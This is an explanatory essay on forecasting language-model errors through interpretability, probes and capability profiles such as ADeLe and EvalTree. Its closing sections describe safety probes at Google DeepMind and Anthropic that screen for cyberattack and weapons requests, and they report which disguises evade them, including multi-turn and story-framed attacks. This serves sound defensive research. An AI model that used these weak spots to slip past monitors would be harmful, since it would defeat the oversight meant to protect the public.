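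A neuron's behavior on the training data may not show what the neuron represents. For example, a translation model might render "the doctor" in Spanish as masculine, and researchers might find a neuron that triggers the masculine form. If every doctor in the training data is male and every man is a doctor, nobody can tell from that data whether the neuron represents "doctor" or "male". The model infers gender from profession only if the neuron represents "doctor". Researchers can find out only by testing new kinds of sentences, and until they do, the neuron's label is a guess.

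Lee and colleagues rate four families of methods against the standard, and none meets all three parts. They rate sparse autoencoders as not reproducible, partly because autoencoders trained on different data find different features. They rate probes as reproducible but only possibly falsifiable and predictive, and attention patterns as failing all three parts. These ratings are judgements about whole families, not measurements. The rating for attention patterns is too harsh, since Li and colleagues used them to predict how unseen models would behave.

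Counterfactual simulation does fairly well by this standard. A failed transplant would count against the proposed mechanism, and the ten changes tested the mechanism's predictions on new inputs. Reproducibility is less certain because nearly all the evidence comes from one model.

### Proving accuracy from a mechanism

A proof is the strictest kind of prediction because it guarantees a result for every input it covers. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) tried to turn an understanding of a model into a guarantee such as "this model gets at least 95% of these questions right". *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the general method as a program that takes a model's weights and a proposed explanation and returns the lowest accuracy consistent with both.

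Researchers trained 151 tiny models to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each model has a single attention head and about 8,300 parameters, roughly a millionth of the size of Llama 3 8B. The head gives each number about 3.4 times as much attention as the next lower integer, then copies whatever it attends to. If the input is 31, 50, 7 and 20, nearly all the attention goes to 50, so the model outputs 50.

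Without understanding the mechanism, the only way to get a guarantee is to run a model on all 16.8 million possible inputs. That gives the exact accuracy, 99.92% on average, and takes about 140 trillion calculations. From the model's structure, the researchers proved that if a model of this kind is right on certain simpler inputs with at most three different numbers, it is also right on mixtures of them. To cover the input 31, 50, 7 and 20, for example, they need only check inputs that contain 50 and 20 along with either 31 or 7. This method takes about 34 million calculations and guarantees an average accuracy of at least 95.3%.

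Using the rest of the mechanism cut the work to about 2 million calculations but lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 70.2%. The explanation is only approximately true, and a proof has to assume that everything the explanation leaves out lowers accuracy as much as possible. Small unexplained errors in one part of the model combine with those in the next, and the worst case grows much faster than the errors. In some versions of the proof, the guaranteed accuracy fell almost to zero for models that were nearly perfect. Gross and colleagues regard these combining errors as the main obstacle, and the problem would presumably be far worse in a model with dozens of layers.

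A guarantee covers only the inputs it was proved for, here four numbers drawn uniformly at random from 0 to 63. Gross and colleagues say the method extends easily to other mixes of inputs, but someone still has to describe those inputs exactly. That is possible for four numbers but hard to imagine for customer emails. When inputs are this easy to describe, random testing would also be enough for most purposes. Ten thousand random tests would estimate the accuracy of one of these models to within about 0.06 percentage points, with a small chance of a larger error that a proof would rule out.

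Proofs can also help researchers choose between explanations. *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (2024) compared explanations of how small networks learn a task from abstract algebra. The paper's own explanation gave a better guarantee with a shorter proof than the earlier ones, which is good evidence that it captures more of what the networks do.

Addition gives the clearest example of a mechanism that predicts failures. *Understanding Addition in Transformers* (2023) studied a one-layer model. *Understanding Addition and Subtraction in Transformers* (Quirke, Neo and Barez, 2024) reports that this model could pass a carry along only a short distance, so it failed when a carry had to cross two or more columns that each add up to 9. For 555 + 446 it gave 901 instead of 1,001, because the carry from the last column reached the tens but not the hundreds.

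Anyone who knew this limit of the mechanism could write a small capability profile of the model, listing the sums it would get wrong and estimating its accuracy. Two random digits add up to 10 or more 45% of the time and to exactly 9 in 10% of cases. The chance that a column produces a carry and the next two columns both add up to 9 is therefore 0.45 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.45%. A five-digit sum has three places where this can start, so the model should fail on about 1.35% of random sums. That matches the 99% accuracy that Quirke and colleagues report.

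Quirke and colleagues fixed the weakness by training larger models, with two or three layers and about 10 million parameters, on extra examples of long carries. The new models sort each column into one of three types. A column that adds up to 10 or more produces a carry, a column that adds up to 8 or less doesn't, and a column that adds up to 9 produces one only if it receives a carry from the column to its right. In 555 + 448, the first two columns add up to 9 and the last to 13, so the carry from the last column passes to the front and the answer is 1,003. Of 46 models that add, subtract or do both, 29 made fewer than ten mistakes in a million test questions.

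The researchers found the same basic circuit in all 27 accurate models that can add. When they disabled everything outside the circuit in one five-digit model, the model kept 94% of its original accuracy. It got nothing right when they left only a random set of parts of the same size active. The circuit's method of adding is exact, but the evidence that the models follow it comes from experiments and test questions, which don't prove that they do. The researchers also point out that Claude 3.5 Haiku adds in a messier way, so its failures would be harder to derive.

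Researchers are trying to extend proofs to larger models and broader claims. *Towards Verifiable Transformers* (2026) uses automatic solvers to check whether a small circuit matches a simple program on every input in a fixed set. In some cases it replaces part of the model with the program to make the check possible. It does not aim to verify whole language models. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026), which reviews this research, notes that proof-based methods still work only on small models because they are hard to scale.

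*Certified Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) starts from a finding about one input, such as which attention head tracks a repeated word, and certifies that the finding holds for every input within a set distance of it. The method works on transformers as large as pretrained language models, a size that earlier methods of this kind had not reached even for claims about a model's output. But the guarantee covers how the mechanism behaves near that one input, not whether the model's answer is right. A change as ordinary as replacing dollars with pounds could well fall outside the certified distance.

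## Can testing a model from the outside give the same profile?

Researchers have not yet used interpretability to produce a capability profile of a full-size commercial model, but they have published several profiles based only on models' answers. They give a model thousands of questions, mark the answers, and look for what the failures have in common. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2026) presents the most ambitious of these methods, ADeLe (annotated demand levels). ADeLe places tasks and models on the same scales, so researchers can use a model's results on old questions to predict how it will do on a new one.

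### Rating tasks and models on the same scales

ADeLe has 18 scales. Eleven describe general abilities, such as quantitative reasoning, logical reasoning and knowing the limits of one's own knowledge. Five describe areas of knowledge, from the natural sciences to everyday life. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how long a competent person would need to answer it. Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5, which covers levels of 5 and above. A separate number measures how hard the answer is to guess, since a question with four options is easier than an open-ended one.

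A written rubric describes every level and gives examples. On quantitative reasoning, finding the price of a $50 shirt after a 20% discount is level 2, and using calculus to find the volume of a solid is level 4. As a rule of thumb, each level up should cut the number of people who can solve a question to about a tenth, though Zhou and colleagues left checking this against real test-takers to later work. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, used the rubrics to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks. Its ratings agreed well with those of five human raters, all of whom had co-written the paper.

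To measure a model, the researchers have it answer all the questions. For each scale, they count only the questions rated at least as high on that scale as on any other, so that a hard chemistry question doesn't lower the model's logic score. They calculate the success rate at each level and fit a falling S-shaped curve to the results. The model's ability is the level where the curve crosses 50%. Llama 3.1 405B, a very large open model from Meta, reaches 4.3 on knowledge of the natural sciences, so it should get well over half of the level 3 questions right and fewer than half of the level 5 ones.

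A model's average score depends on the mix of questions much more than its ability level does. Llama answered 62% of the natural science questions correctly. Zhou and colleagues point out that if the test contained hundreds of copies of the hardest ones, the average would fall below 40%. Llama's ability level would still be 4.3, because the curve depends only on the success rate at each level.

The ratings also explain results that otherwise look contradictory. A 14-billion-parameter model that DeepSeek trained to imitate its R1 model scored 90.5% on GSM8K, 61.8% on an easy set of olympiad problems, 59.1% on the science benchmark GPQA and 13.3% on a hard olympiad set. Each benchmark's creators present it as a test of reasoning. According to the ratings, the hard olympiad set demands much more reasoning than the easy one, while GPQA demands less reasoning than the easy set but a lot of specialist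 knowledge.

### One sum, worked through

By the rubrics, the sum 21251 + 2835 should rate about 2 on quantitative reasoning, 1 on logical reasoning and 0 on inductive reasoning, the same as a typical GSM8K problem. DeepSeek's 14B model has abilities of 4.5, 4.3 and 4.2 on these scales.

Zhou and colleagues give a simple formula for turning the two sets of numbers into a forecast. It subtracts the demand from the ability on each scale and converts the difference with the function that probes use, 1/(1 + e^−x). The differences here are 2.5, 3.3 and 4.2, which become 0.92, 0.96 and 0.99. One version of the formula then takes their geometric mean, the cube root of their product. The result is 0.96, so the panel would read "about 96% reliable". The full formula also includes the other 15 scales and a term for guessing.

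The model's score of 90.5% on GSM8K suggests that this is roughly right for easy questions, but the formula's forecasts are far too high for hard ones. It gives 49% for an olympiad problem with demands of 5, 4 and 4, while the model solved only 13.3% of the hard set. Averaging lets a strength make up for a weakness, but a model that can't do one necessary step usually fails the whole problem.

Lengthening the sum to 5205175017521571 + 68270867426872052 raises its rating for unusualness from 2 to 3, since both sums are examples in the rubrics. Its quantitative reasoning rating should stay the same, because Zhou and colleagues treat many simple steps as a longer task, not one that needs more reasoning. The forecast from the three scales is therefore still 96%. But Baherwani and colleagues found that two extra digits can be enough to make models fail at multiplication when they answer without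 written steps. Scales general enough to cover law, chemistry and poetry barely reflect the effect of extra digits. A panel for accountants would need a separate scale for the number of digits, which the method allows.

### How good the forecasts are

The formula needs no training, and its best version had an average AUROC of 0.76. Zhou and colleagues got better results by training a random forest, which combines the predictions of many decision trees, on the 18 ratings and the guessing number for each question. They trained a separate forest for each of 15 models and tested it on new questions from tasks in its training data, on tasks left out of that data, and on whole benchmarks left out of it. The table gives the average AUROC, weighted toward the more accurate models.

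| What the predictor uses | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 19 numbers | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| The six most informative | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.74 |
| Only unusualness, length and guessability | 0.74 | 0.70 | 0.64 |

A Llama model trained to predict success from the question text matched the ratings on familiar tasks (0.84) and did somewhat worse on new ones (0.79). On new benchmarks, its performance dropped much more than that of the ratings. The ratings were also far better calibrated, with average errors of about 1 percentage point on familiar tasks, 2 on new tasks and 4 on new benchmarks.

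Three facts about a question's form, none of which concerns any skill, account for much of the predictive success on familiar tasks (last row of the table). Mixing benchmarks also makes prediction easier. GPT-4o's accuracy ranged from 27% on a chemistry benchmark to 99% on date arithmetic, so a predictor that only recognised which benchmark a question came from would rank many pairs of questions correctly. The 0.75 on new benchmarks is the most relevant figure for a user with an unfamiliar task. Most of the extra drop there came from the reasoning models.

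Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a plain-language account of the work, gives the accuracy of the forecasts as "approximately 88%" for GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B. In the paper's tables, 0.88 is the AUROC for GPT-4o on familiar tasks, not the share of forecasts that were correct. GPT-4o answered 71% of the questions correctly, so always forecasting success would have been 71% accurate.

The 15 models run from OpenAI's old Babbage-002 to its reasoning model o1, and none is close to the leading models of 2026. The battery also has very few good questions at level 5 or above, which are needed to find the limits of today's strongest models. In an essay urging others to adopt the method, the ADeLe Team acknowledge that much more powerful models and agents have appeared since they built it, and ask for help with a new version. The method doesn't depend on old models, though. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*,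 a 2026 paper, already uses the ratings to train predictors that estimate the risk of an error before a model writes anything.

*PredictaBoard* (2025) is a benchmark for this kind of forecasting. It provides strong models' results on each question in popular datasets and scores pairs of a model and an outside predictor. A pair's score can improve because the predictor gets better or because developers train a model whose failures are easier to predict. Ordinary leaderboards don't reward predictable failures, but an accounting firm might reasonably prefer a model that is right 85% of the time and fails predictably to one that is right 90% of the time and fails unpredictably.

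### A tree of skills

ADeLe uses the same scales for every model and task, but *EvalTree* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2025) works out its list of skills from the test itself. A language model first writes a short description of the skill that each question needs. A second program turns the descriptions into numbers and groups similar ones, then splits each group into smaller groups until every branch ends in a single question. The language model then names each group by summarising the groups below it. The resulting tree might run from mathematics to algebra to factoring expressions.

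Next, EvalTree looks for branches where the tested model does badly. Suppose the user sets the threshold at 60% accuracy. If the model gets 4 of 10 questions in a group right, that could easily be bad luck, since a model with a true rate of 60% would do that badly about 17% of the time. With 16 of 40 right, the chance falls below 1%, and EvalTree counts the group as weak. It reports a group only if the larger subgroups are also weak. If a model fails at abstract algebra but is fine at basic operations, "weak at algebra" would be misleading, so EvalTree keeps searching further down the tree.

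On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, GPT-4o mini solved 75.1% of problems that involved counting combinations and arrangements but 49.1% of those that involved using trigonometry to analyse geometric figures. A user can read such a profile directly. Zeng and colleagues report that EvalTree found weaknesses more precisely and completely than two earlier methods. Developers can also use its findings, since practice data aimed at the weaknesses raised accuracy on MATH 2.5 times as much as data aimed at mathematics in general.

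The tree can only include skills that the benchmark covers. The method also runs many statistical tests without correcting for their number, so some of the weaknesses it reports will be due to chance. Zeng and colleagues leave it to users to set a stricter threshold.

In *Automated Capability Evaluation of Foundation Models*, Afkanpour, Dige and Tavakoli (2025) aim to measure skills that nobody has tested. They had OpenAI's o4-mini divide mathematics into 78 skills, write about 109 problems for each, and write and check the solutions. The researchers inspected a sample by hand. The profile shows differences between models that look similar overall. For instance, OpenAI's o3-mini was slightly ahead in arithmetic and number theory, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet did better in linear algebra.

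Their method then places the skills on a map, with similar descriptions close together. After testing the model on a few skills, it estimates the rest from their neighbours, gives each estimate a margin of error, and can next test the skill with the widest margin. This saves a lot of testing if neighbouring skills have similar success rates, but they may not. Nikankin and colleagues found Llama 3 70B far worse at division than at multiplication, even though any map of skills would put the two side by side.

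### How uneven is a model?

Researchers call this unevenness jaggedness. Morris, Altman and colleagues (2026) at Google DeepMind proposed a way to measure it in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. People are uneven too, so the paper defines jaggedness as a difference from the typical human pattern. For each task, the researchers take the model's score x, subtract the human average μ, and divide by the human standard deviation σ:

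z = (x − μ)/σ

They cap z at 3 in either direction so that one superhuman skill doesn't outweigh the rest. The list of z values is the jaggedness profile, and its standard deviation is the jaggedness index. An index of 0 means the model is ahead of people, or behind them, by the same amount on every skill.

The example uses two tasks. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20 on the 2025 AIME, a 15-question mathematics contest where the human average was 6.24 and the standard deviation 3.5, so its z value was 1.99. On ARC-AGI-1, a set of visual puzzles, it scored 41% against a human average of 64.2%, for a z value of −1.02. Its index was 1.50. Gemini 3 Pro, a later model, had z values of 2.29 and 0.47 and an index of 0.91, which would make it the smoother model.

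The tests cause part of that smoothing. A perfect AIME score gives a z of only 2.50, so Gemini 3 Pro could improve little there but a lot on the puzzles. Any model that got everything right on both tests would have an index of 0.47, however uneven it was on harder material. The human averages also come from different groups, since the people who take the AIME are good at mathematics. Morris and colleagues offer the numbers as an illustration and leave measuring real models to future research.

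For a user, the profile matters more than the index, and its usefulness depends on the choice of tasks. Morris and colleagues suggest three kinds of task list: mental abilities, practical skills, and the jobs people actually give to AI. Practical skills would suit the accounting firm best, but one standard catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. They also note that tools such as calculators and search engines affect performance, so a product's profile may be quite different from that of the model inside it.

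Researchers still disagree about how many numbers a profile needs. The ADeLe Team list three statistical studies of benchmark scores that found one, two and three underlying abilities in language models. They blame the disagreement on changing sets of models and on tests that cover too little, and argue that one to three abilities can't explain jaggedness anyway. Their own results give some support to using fewer numbers, because six forecast success almost as well as 19. But both counts come from a set of 2024 benchmarks with few questions about space or other people's minds, so neither is much evidence about skills that those benchmarks leave out.

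### What a model's own answers reveal

A user can also ask the model how sure it is, or ask the same question several times and check whether the answers agree. Zhou and colleagues write that such methods forecast no better than outside predictors, and most require running the model first. Cencerrado and colleagues found that stated confidence was close to useless in several of the small models they tested, though it beat the trivia probe on sums in the largest model.

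Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree works well for catching random errors but misses consistent ones. GPT-J tends to answer 85 when the sum is 95 because its circuit makes that mistake likely, and a model that makes the same mistake every time gives answers that always agree. But if a model gets 90% of 1,000-digit sums right and its slips fall on random columns, two attempts at the same sum will almost never contain the same slip. The two totals would agree about 81% of the time, and nearly every agreed total would be right. This check requires a second full run of the model.

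A simpler signal is whether the model answers at all, because some models admit that they don't know. Its usefulness depends on the model's guessing rate. That rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model either gets wrong or says it can't answer.

This rate can be converted into AUROC, the measure used for probes. If an answer counts as a forecast of success and a refusal as a forecast of failure, every right answer ranks above every refusal and ties with every wrong answer. The AUROC is then 1 − h/2, where h is the rate. A model that guesses on 60% of the questions it can't get right would score 0.70, and one that guesses on 4% of them would score 0.98. An answer from the second model is good evidence that it knows, much better than an answer from the first.

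A low rate doesn't make a model more useful, though. Suppose one model gets 80 of 100 questions right and answers half of the rest wrongly, while another gets 50 right and answers a tenth of the rest wrongly. The first gives 10 wrong answers and the second gives only 5, but the second leaves 45 questions blank. It may have been able to answer some of those correctly, since the rate doesn't rise when a model declines too readily. A rate measured on factual questions is also a poor guide to other skills. A model that declines history questions it can't answer may still confidently give a wrong total in arithmetic.

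### What activations add

Testing from the outside currently works better than interpretability tools for building a capability profile. It works on closed models such as GPT-4o and o1, which outsiders can't probe, and it can cover a whole product, including its tools. Forecasts from outside testing across 63 tasks stayed fairly well calibrated on new benchmarks, whereas the percentages from Zhang and colleagues' probes were off by 25 to 28 points on harder mathematics. For warnings about single questions of a familiar kind, a classifier that reads the text does about as well as a probe.

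Predicting performance from activations takes less computation than some outside methods. To forecast performance on one new question, ADeLe needs GPT-4o to rate the question on 18 scales, with up to 1,000 tokens of output per rating. Checking whether a model's repeated answers agree means running the model again. A probe reads numbers that the model computes anyway, so it adds almost no delay. A small text classifier also takes little computation, so the reason to prefer a probe is its performance on unfamiliar questions. The trivia probe carried over better than the classifier to questions about cities and birth years.

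ADeLe's ratings also carry over to new tasks, perhaps as well as a probe does. Zhou and colleagues compared them only with predictors that read the question text, and Cencerrado and colleagues did not try demand ratings. If the ratings matched a probe on the same unfamiliar questions, reading the activations would add little except speed. If a probe still predicted failures among questions with identical ratings, it would be detecting something about the model that no description of the task could provide.

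A model's activations can also reveal knowledge that is missing from its answers. In the clearest case, an experiment by Gottesman and Geva, extra training damaged LLaMA 2 7B's answers about some subjects but did not lower the score from their probe, KEEN. An outside test would have correctly warned users about these subjects, where KEEN's score would have misled them. But the same test would have suggested to the developer that the model had lost the knowledge, which was still in its middle layers.

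## Why does no such dashboard exist?

Anyone can measure how reliable a model is at a skill by testing it, so a dashboard that reads activations has to offer something that testing doesn't. That is hard, partly because developers need test results to build the dashboard.

### Graded answers come first

To train a probe that predicts success at long addition, a developer needs long sums that the model has answered and somebody has graded. Counting the correct answers gives the figure for the dashboard panel before the probe exists. The trivia probe in *No Answer Needed* worked well with 160 questions. If a developer grades 160 long sums and the model gets 112 right, its success rate is 70%, with a margin of error of about 7 percentage points, which is already usable in a capability profile.

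The probe can still flag individual totals that may be wrong. It might also help with a skill that nobody has graded, or with a new mixture of familiar questions. If the accounting firm's columns are longer than the ones in the test, a developer could run the probe on 5,000 of the firm's own columns and average its percentage estimates without grading any of them. This would work only if the estimates stayed accurate on the longer columns.

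*On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026) tested how well probes work on questions unlike those they were trained on. The probes estimate confidence that a model can handle a question, rather than confidence in one finished response. They did well on questions like those in their training data and reasonably well on different datasets from the same domain, especially in mathematics. They did not consistently carry over to another domain, such as from factual questions to mathematics. A probe trained on graded answers can therefore help forecast performance on similar questions, but it is least dependable on untested skills, where a forecast would save the most work.

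Training on more varied tasks might let a probe forecast skills it wasn't trained on, since it helped the predictors of Kadavath and colleagues and of Zhao and colleagues. If a probe trained on 200 skills gave reliable forecasts for the next 50, developers would have to grade only the first 200. But the probe would have to beat ADeLe, which already makes such forecasts without using activations.

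### Most warnings would be false

A warning light for single answers has a different problem. Good models are seldom wrong, so false warnings can outnumber true ones. Suppose a model answers 10,000 questions and gets 500 wrong, and the light flags 80% of the wrong answers and 20% of the right ones. It gives 400 true warnings and 1,900 false ones, so only 17% of its warnings are correct.

This imaginary light is about as good as the best probes that use only the question. If the scores of right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, it has an AUROC of 0.88, the same as Di Cicco's probe for code. The table applies the light to models with different error rates.

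| Wrong answers in 10,000 | True warnings | False warnings | Share deserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 | 2,400 | 1,400 | 63% |
| 500 | 400 | 1,900 | 17% |
| 100 | 80 | 1,980 | 4% |

As the model improves, a smaller share of the light's warnings are correct, even though the light is just as good at telling right answers from wrong ones. If the model gets 500 answers wrong, the light could falsely flag only about 4% of the right answers for half its warnings to be correct, which would take an AUROC of about 0.97. If the model gets 100 wrong, it would take 0.99.

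A warning light with many false alarms can still save time. An accountant who checks all 2,300 flagged answers finds 400 errors, or about one for every six checks, while checking answers at random would find one for every twenty. If each check takes five minutes, the light cuts the time spent per error from 100 minutes to about 29. Of the 7,700 answers without a warning, only 100 are wrong, which is 1.3% compared with 5% overall. Someone who can tolerate that error rate could skip checking those answers. But people may stop reading warnings when about five out of six are false, and then the light won't save them any time.

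### A good ranking with the wrong percentages

A profile needs percentages that match how often the model is right, and AUROC doesn't measure that. A probe might have an AUROC of 0.80 on both short and long sums, while the model gets 95% of the short sums right and 60% of the long ones. AUROC measures only how well the probe ranks correct answers above incorrect ones within each group.

Calibration error measures how far predicted probabilities are from actual success rates, which AUROC leaves out. Researchers sort predictions into bands, such as 70% to 80%, and average the gaps between each band's average prediction and its actual success rate. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) describes a probe that uses a model's activations to predict whether the model has seen enough of a video to answer a question about it. On familiar data the probe's calibration error was 10 to 14 percentage points, which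 the paper considers too high for deciding when a model should answer. On an outside benchmark the error was 81 points. The probe was right 14% of the time there with its old cut-off, and 87% of the time with a cut-off chosen for the new data.

The two accuracy figures add up to about 100%, which suggests that with the old cut-off the probe gave nearly every case the same, usually wrong, verdict. If so, a rule that always gave the opposite verdict would have been right about 86% of the time, and the repaired probe did hardly better.

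The repair also needs labelled examples from the new benchmark, and according to the paper, two other corrections can't replace them. Temperature scaling makes all predictions more or less extreme by the same factor, so it can turn 60% into 55% but never into 45%, and the verdicts at a 50% cut-off stay the same. The other method estimates how common each outcome is from how often the probe predicts it, which fails when the probe predicts the same outcome almost every time.

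Labels improved accuracy only when the two outcomes occurred in different proportions in the new data than in the data used to set up the probe. When the proportions matched, using the labels made accuracy slightly worse. For a probe that predicts whether the model's answers are right, the share of right answers is the model's success rate on the new skill. So a developer would need to know that success rate, which is what the dashboard is supposed to show, to decide whether to correct the probe.

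Better ranking can improve calibration on new tasks, though. *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) trained reasoning models to state the confidence that a probe had read from their activations, and tested the probe's percentages and ranking separately. The percentages alone cut the calibration error on familiar tasks from 9.6 to 4.7 points, but left it at about 23 points on unfamiliar ones. The ranking alone lowered the error on unfamiliar tasks to 14.5 points, and the full method lowered it to 11.3. A likely reason is that a rescaled percentage fits only the tasks used to set the scale, whereas a model that has learned which questions it tends to fail can lower its confidence when a new task contains many of them. An error of 11 points would still make a rating like "80% reliable" imprecise.

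The method that best ranks a model's likely failures can give less accurate percentages. *CALIBER* (2026) describes a way to train models to state their confidence both before and after reasoning, which would suit a panel that gives a forecast and then updates it. Two other training methods sometimes predicted failure slightly better than CALIBER, but their calibration was worse. CALIBER's percentages were still some way off on unfamiliar subjects.

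Even a panel with no overall calibration error can mislead its users. Suppose it rates every sum 80% likely to be right, but the model gets 95% of short sums right and 65% of long ones. If half the sums are short and half are long, the average is 80%, so the panel passes the usual test even though its rating for long sums is 15 points too high. *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes* (2026) shows how to look for such groups. Its method uses the content of the question as well as the stated confidence to learn a map of where a model is overconfident or underconfident. Corrections based on this map reduced the error in the worst regions more than corrections based on confidence alone. However, the method needs graded answers from each region.

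### What would the rows be?

A capability profile also needs a list of skills, and researchers have not agreed on one. The profiles from outside testing use 18 general scales, 78 branches of mathematics, or a tree built from the test itself. One catalogue of occupational skills has about 14,000 entries. At 160 graded answers per entry, profiling one model would take 2.24 million answers, and each figure would still have a margin of error of several points. An accounting firm might need only a dozen skills, or about 2,000 graded answers, so a dashboard for one trade is much more realistic than a general one.

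A row can also be too broad, as GPT-5's uneven results on long addition showed. Interpretability might help by suggesting which rows to include, though ordinary testing would still supply the figures. Transluce's Monitor showed Bible-verse neurons firing on a question about decimals, which suggests testing decimals that look like verse numbers. The circuit in the one-layer addition model suggests a separate row for long carries.

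To find all the rows this way, researchers would have to understand most of a model's parts. Sparse autoencoders haven't made that possible. Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a "God" feature that turned out to respond to any vaguely religious or awe-inspiring text. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, is more hopeful about reading neurons directly. In *I Can See Everything*, Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Cammarata's estimates for Qwen3-32B, which count the positive and negative sides of each neuron separately. Roughly 90% of these sides have one main job, about 7% have two related ones, and 2% to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata reports similar results for models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3, but calls his account a working hypothesis. Mowshowitz considers the work important but partly overstated, and warns against comparing the 90% with an older figure of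 1.7%, because the two measure different things.

Even a complete list of what each neuron does would not be a capability profile, since Llama 3 8B has the right rules even for the arithmetic problems it gets wrong. Explanations of a model's parts can also be illusions. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) is named after an experiment in which neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond to the people's emotions, because it tested many regions without correcting for chance. Probes, sparse autoencoders and even experiments that alter a network's parts can likewise produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights, which have learned nothing.

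Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against a specific alternative explanation. For an error predictor, one such test would be to train the same probe on activations from an untrained copy of the model. An untrained network still produces different activations for different questions, so this probe might learn that long questions are hard. Only the real probe's advantage over this one would come from what the model has learned.

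### New versions, closed models and calculators

A probe's weights fit the activations of one version of one model, so a company would probably have to retrain the probe after each update. Retraining takes little computing power, but the labels are a bigger problem. Whether the model gets a question right can change with every version, so the new model's answers have to be graded first. Computers can grade sums, code and trivia at little cost, but experts would have to grade contract summaries or medical advice again for each version.

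Outsiders can't build probes for closed models, but the company that runs one could send a probe's score with each answer. Customers couldn't inspect the probe, but they could test its calibration by grading a sample of answers. The obstacle may be as much commercial as technical, since a company has little reason to label its own answers "60% reliable" unless customers demand it.

For some skills, letting the model run code is better than warning that it may fail. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results with code execution suggest that a model with this ability rarely needs a dashboard panel about long addition. Probes are easiest to train for the skills that computers can grade most easily, because grading supplies the training labels, and these are often skills that a program can perform itself.

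Probes would be more valuable where checking an answer is possible but expensive. For example, lawyers could grade 2,000 contract summaries, and a probe trained on their grades could then screen the next 100,000. No program could replace the lawyers, and the cost of their grading would be spread over many summaries. But most probes described so far were trained on trivia, sums, puzzles and code, so there is little evidence about how well they would do on work like this.

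### Probes already at work

Two of the largest AI companies have used probes outside the laboratory, but for a different purpose. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels et al., 2026) describes Google DeepMind probes that read Gemini 2.5 Flash's activations to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The results informed the probes that Google now uses in public versions of Gemini.

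The main probe they selected gives each token a score, takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens, and keeps the highest average. This stops the rest of a long prompt from diluting the score of a short harmful passage. A simpler probe that averaged over the whole prompt missed 99% of the attacks hidden in very long prompts. The table compares the selected probe with Gemini 2.5 Flash itself, which the researchers instructed to judge each request.

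| Test requests | Probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as judge |
|---|---|---|
| **False alarms** | | |
| Ordinary short requests | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Ordinary very long requests | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless security questions | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| **Missed attacks** | | |
| Short attacks | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks in very long prompts | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over several messages | 26.3% | 13.5% |
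| Attacks with known disguises | 2.4% | 8.7% |
| Attacks newly disguised as stories | 42.5% | 20.7% |

These figures come from test sets, not from live use. The probe matches a capable language model on short attacks and costs less than a ten-thousandth as much to run, but it does much worse on attacks spread over several messages or hidden in a story. Kramár and colleagues say probes remain fragile when requests differ from their training data, which is also the main weakness of the probes that predict correct answers. An earlier type of probe missed 88% of the attacks in very long prompts when trained only on short ones. Adding long prompts to its training data cut this to 1.3%, but made training 22 times as expensive.

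When they set the cut-off, they counted a false alarm on an ordinary request ten times as much as a missed attack, because real attacks are very rare. When the probe is unsure, a second system can decide. Sending about 8% of requests to Gemini 2.5 Flash gave a lower error than using the probe or Flash alone, although the margins of error are wide.

Anthropic's system has the same two stages. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a probe that reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations while it writes a reply, to detect whether it is helping with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. If the probe's score passes a cut-off, a separate classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5 reads the conversation, and the system combines the two scores with weights of 0.55 and 0.45. In December 2025, Anthropic ran the system in the background on real traffic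 to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The probe sent about 5.5% of the traffic to the second classifier, and the full system flagged 0.05% for refusal.

The second stage therefore cleared about 109 of every 110 conversations that the probe had flagged. The probe would have raised far too many false alarms to be a warning light for users, but it worked well as a filter for the second stage. The whole system used 3.5% of the computing power of Anthropic's previous safeguard. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours trying to break it and found one serious weakness, but no method that worked on all eight target questions.

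Cunningham and colleagues also found evidence that activations provide useful information that text classifiers miss. Their probe's scores agreed less with a text classifier's scores than two text classifiers' scores agreed with each other, and combining the probe with a text classifier stopped more attacks than combining the two text classifiers. However, the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the text classifiers did.

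These are large commercial models, so the success of their probes is better evidence about the leading models of 2026 than results from small open models. But misuse is easier to probe for than error, because its labels stay valid when the company releases a new model. Whether a request asks for a nerve agent depends on the words of the request, so Cunningham and colleagues, who developed their probe on Claude Sonnet 4, could build one for Sonnet 4.5 without relabelling every conversation. Labels for error have to be redone for each model, because different models get different questions wrong.

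Developers can also produce examples of misuse on demand. Anthropic generated its training conversations from a written list of what is and isn't allowed, and had a classifier label them. Developers have to collect examples of a model's mistakes instead, as Sun and colleagues did with Gemma's wrong sums. A misuse probe also covers one narrow subject and needs only a good cut-off, while a profile needs accurate percentages for many skills.

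The two-stage design could also reduce false alarms about wrong answers. The light in the earlier example gave 400 true warnings and 1,900 false ones. If a second check, such as a stronger model, judged 95% of those flagged answers correctly, it would confirm 380 of the true warnings and 95 of the false ones. The user would then see 475 warnings, 80% of them correct. The second check would have to run on 23% of all answers.

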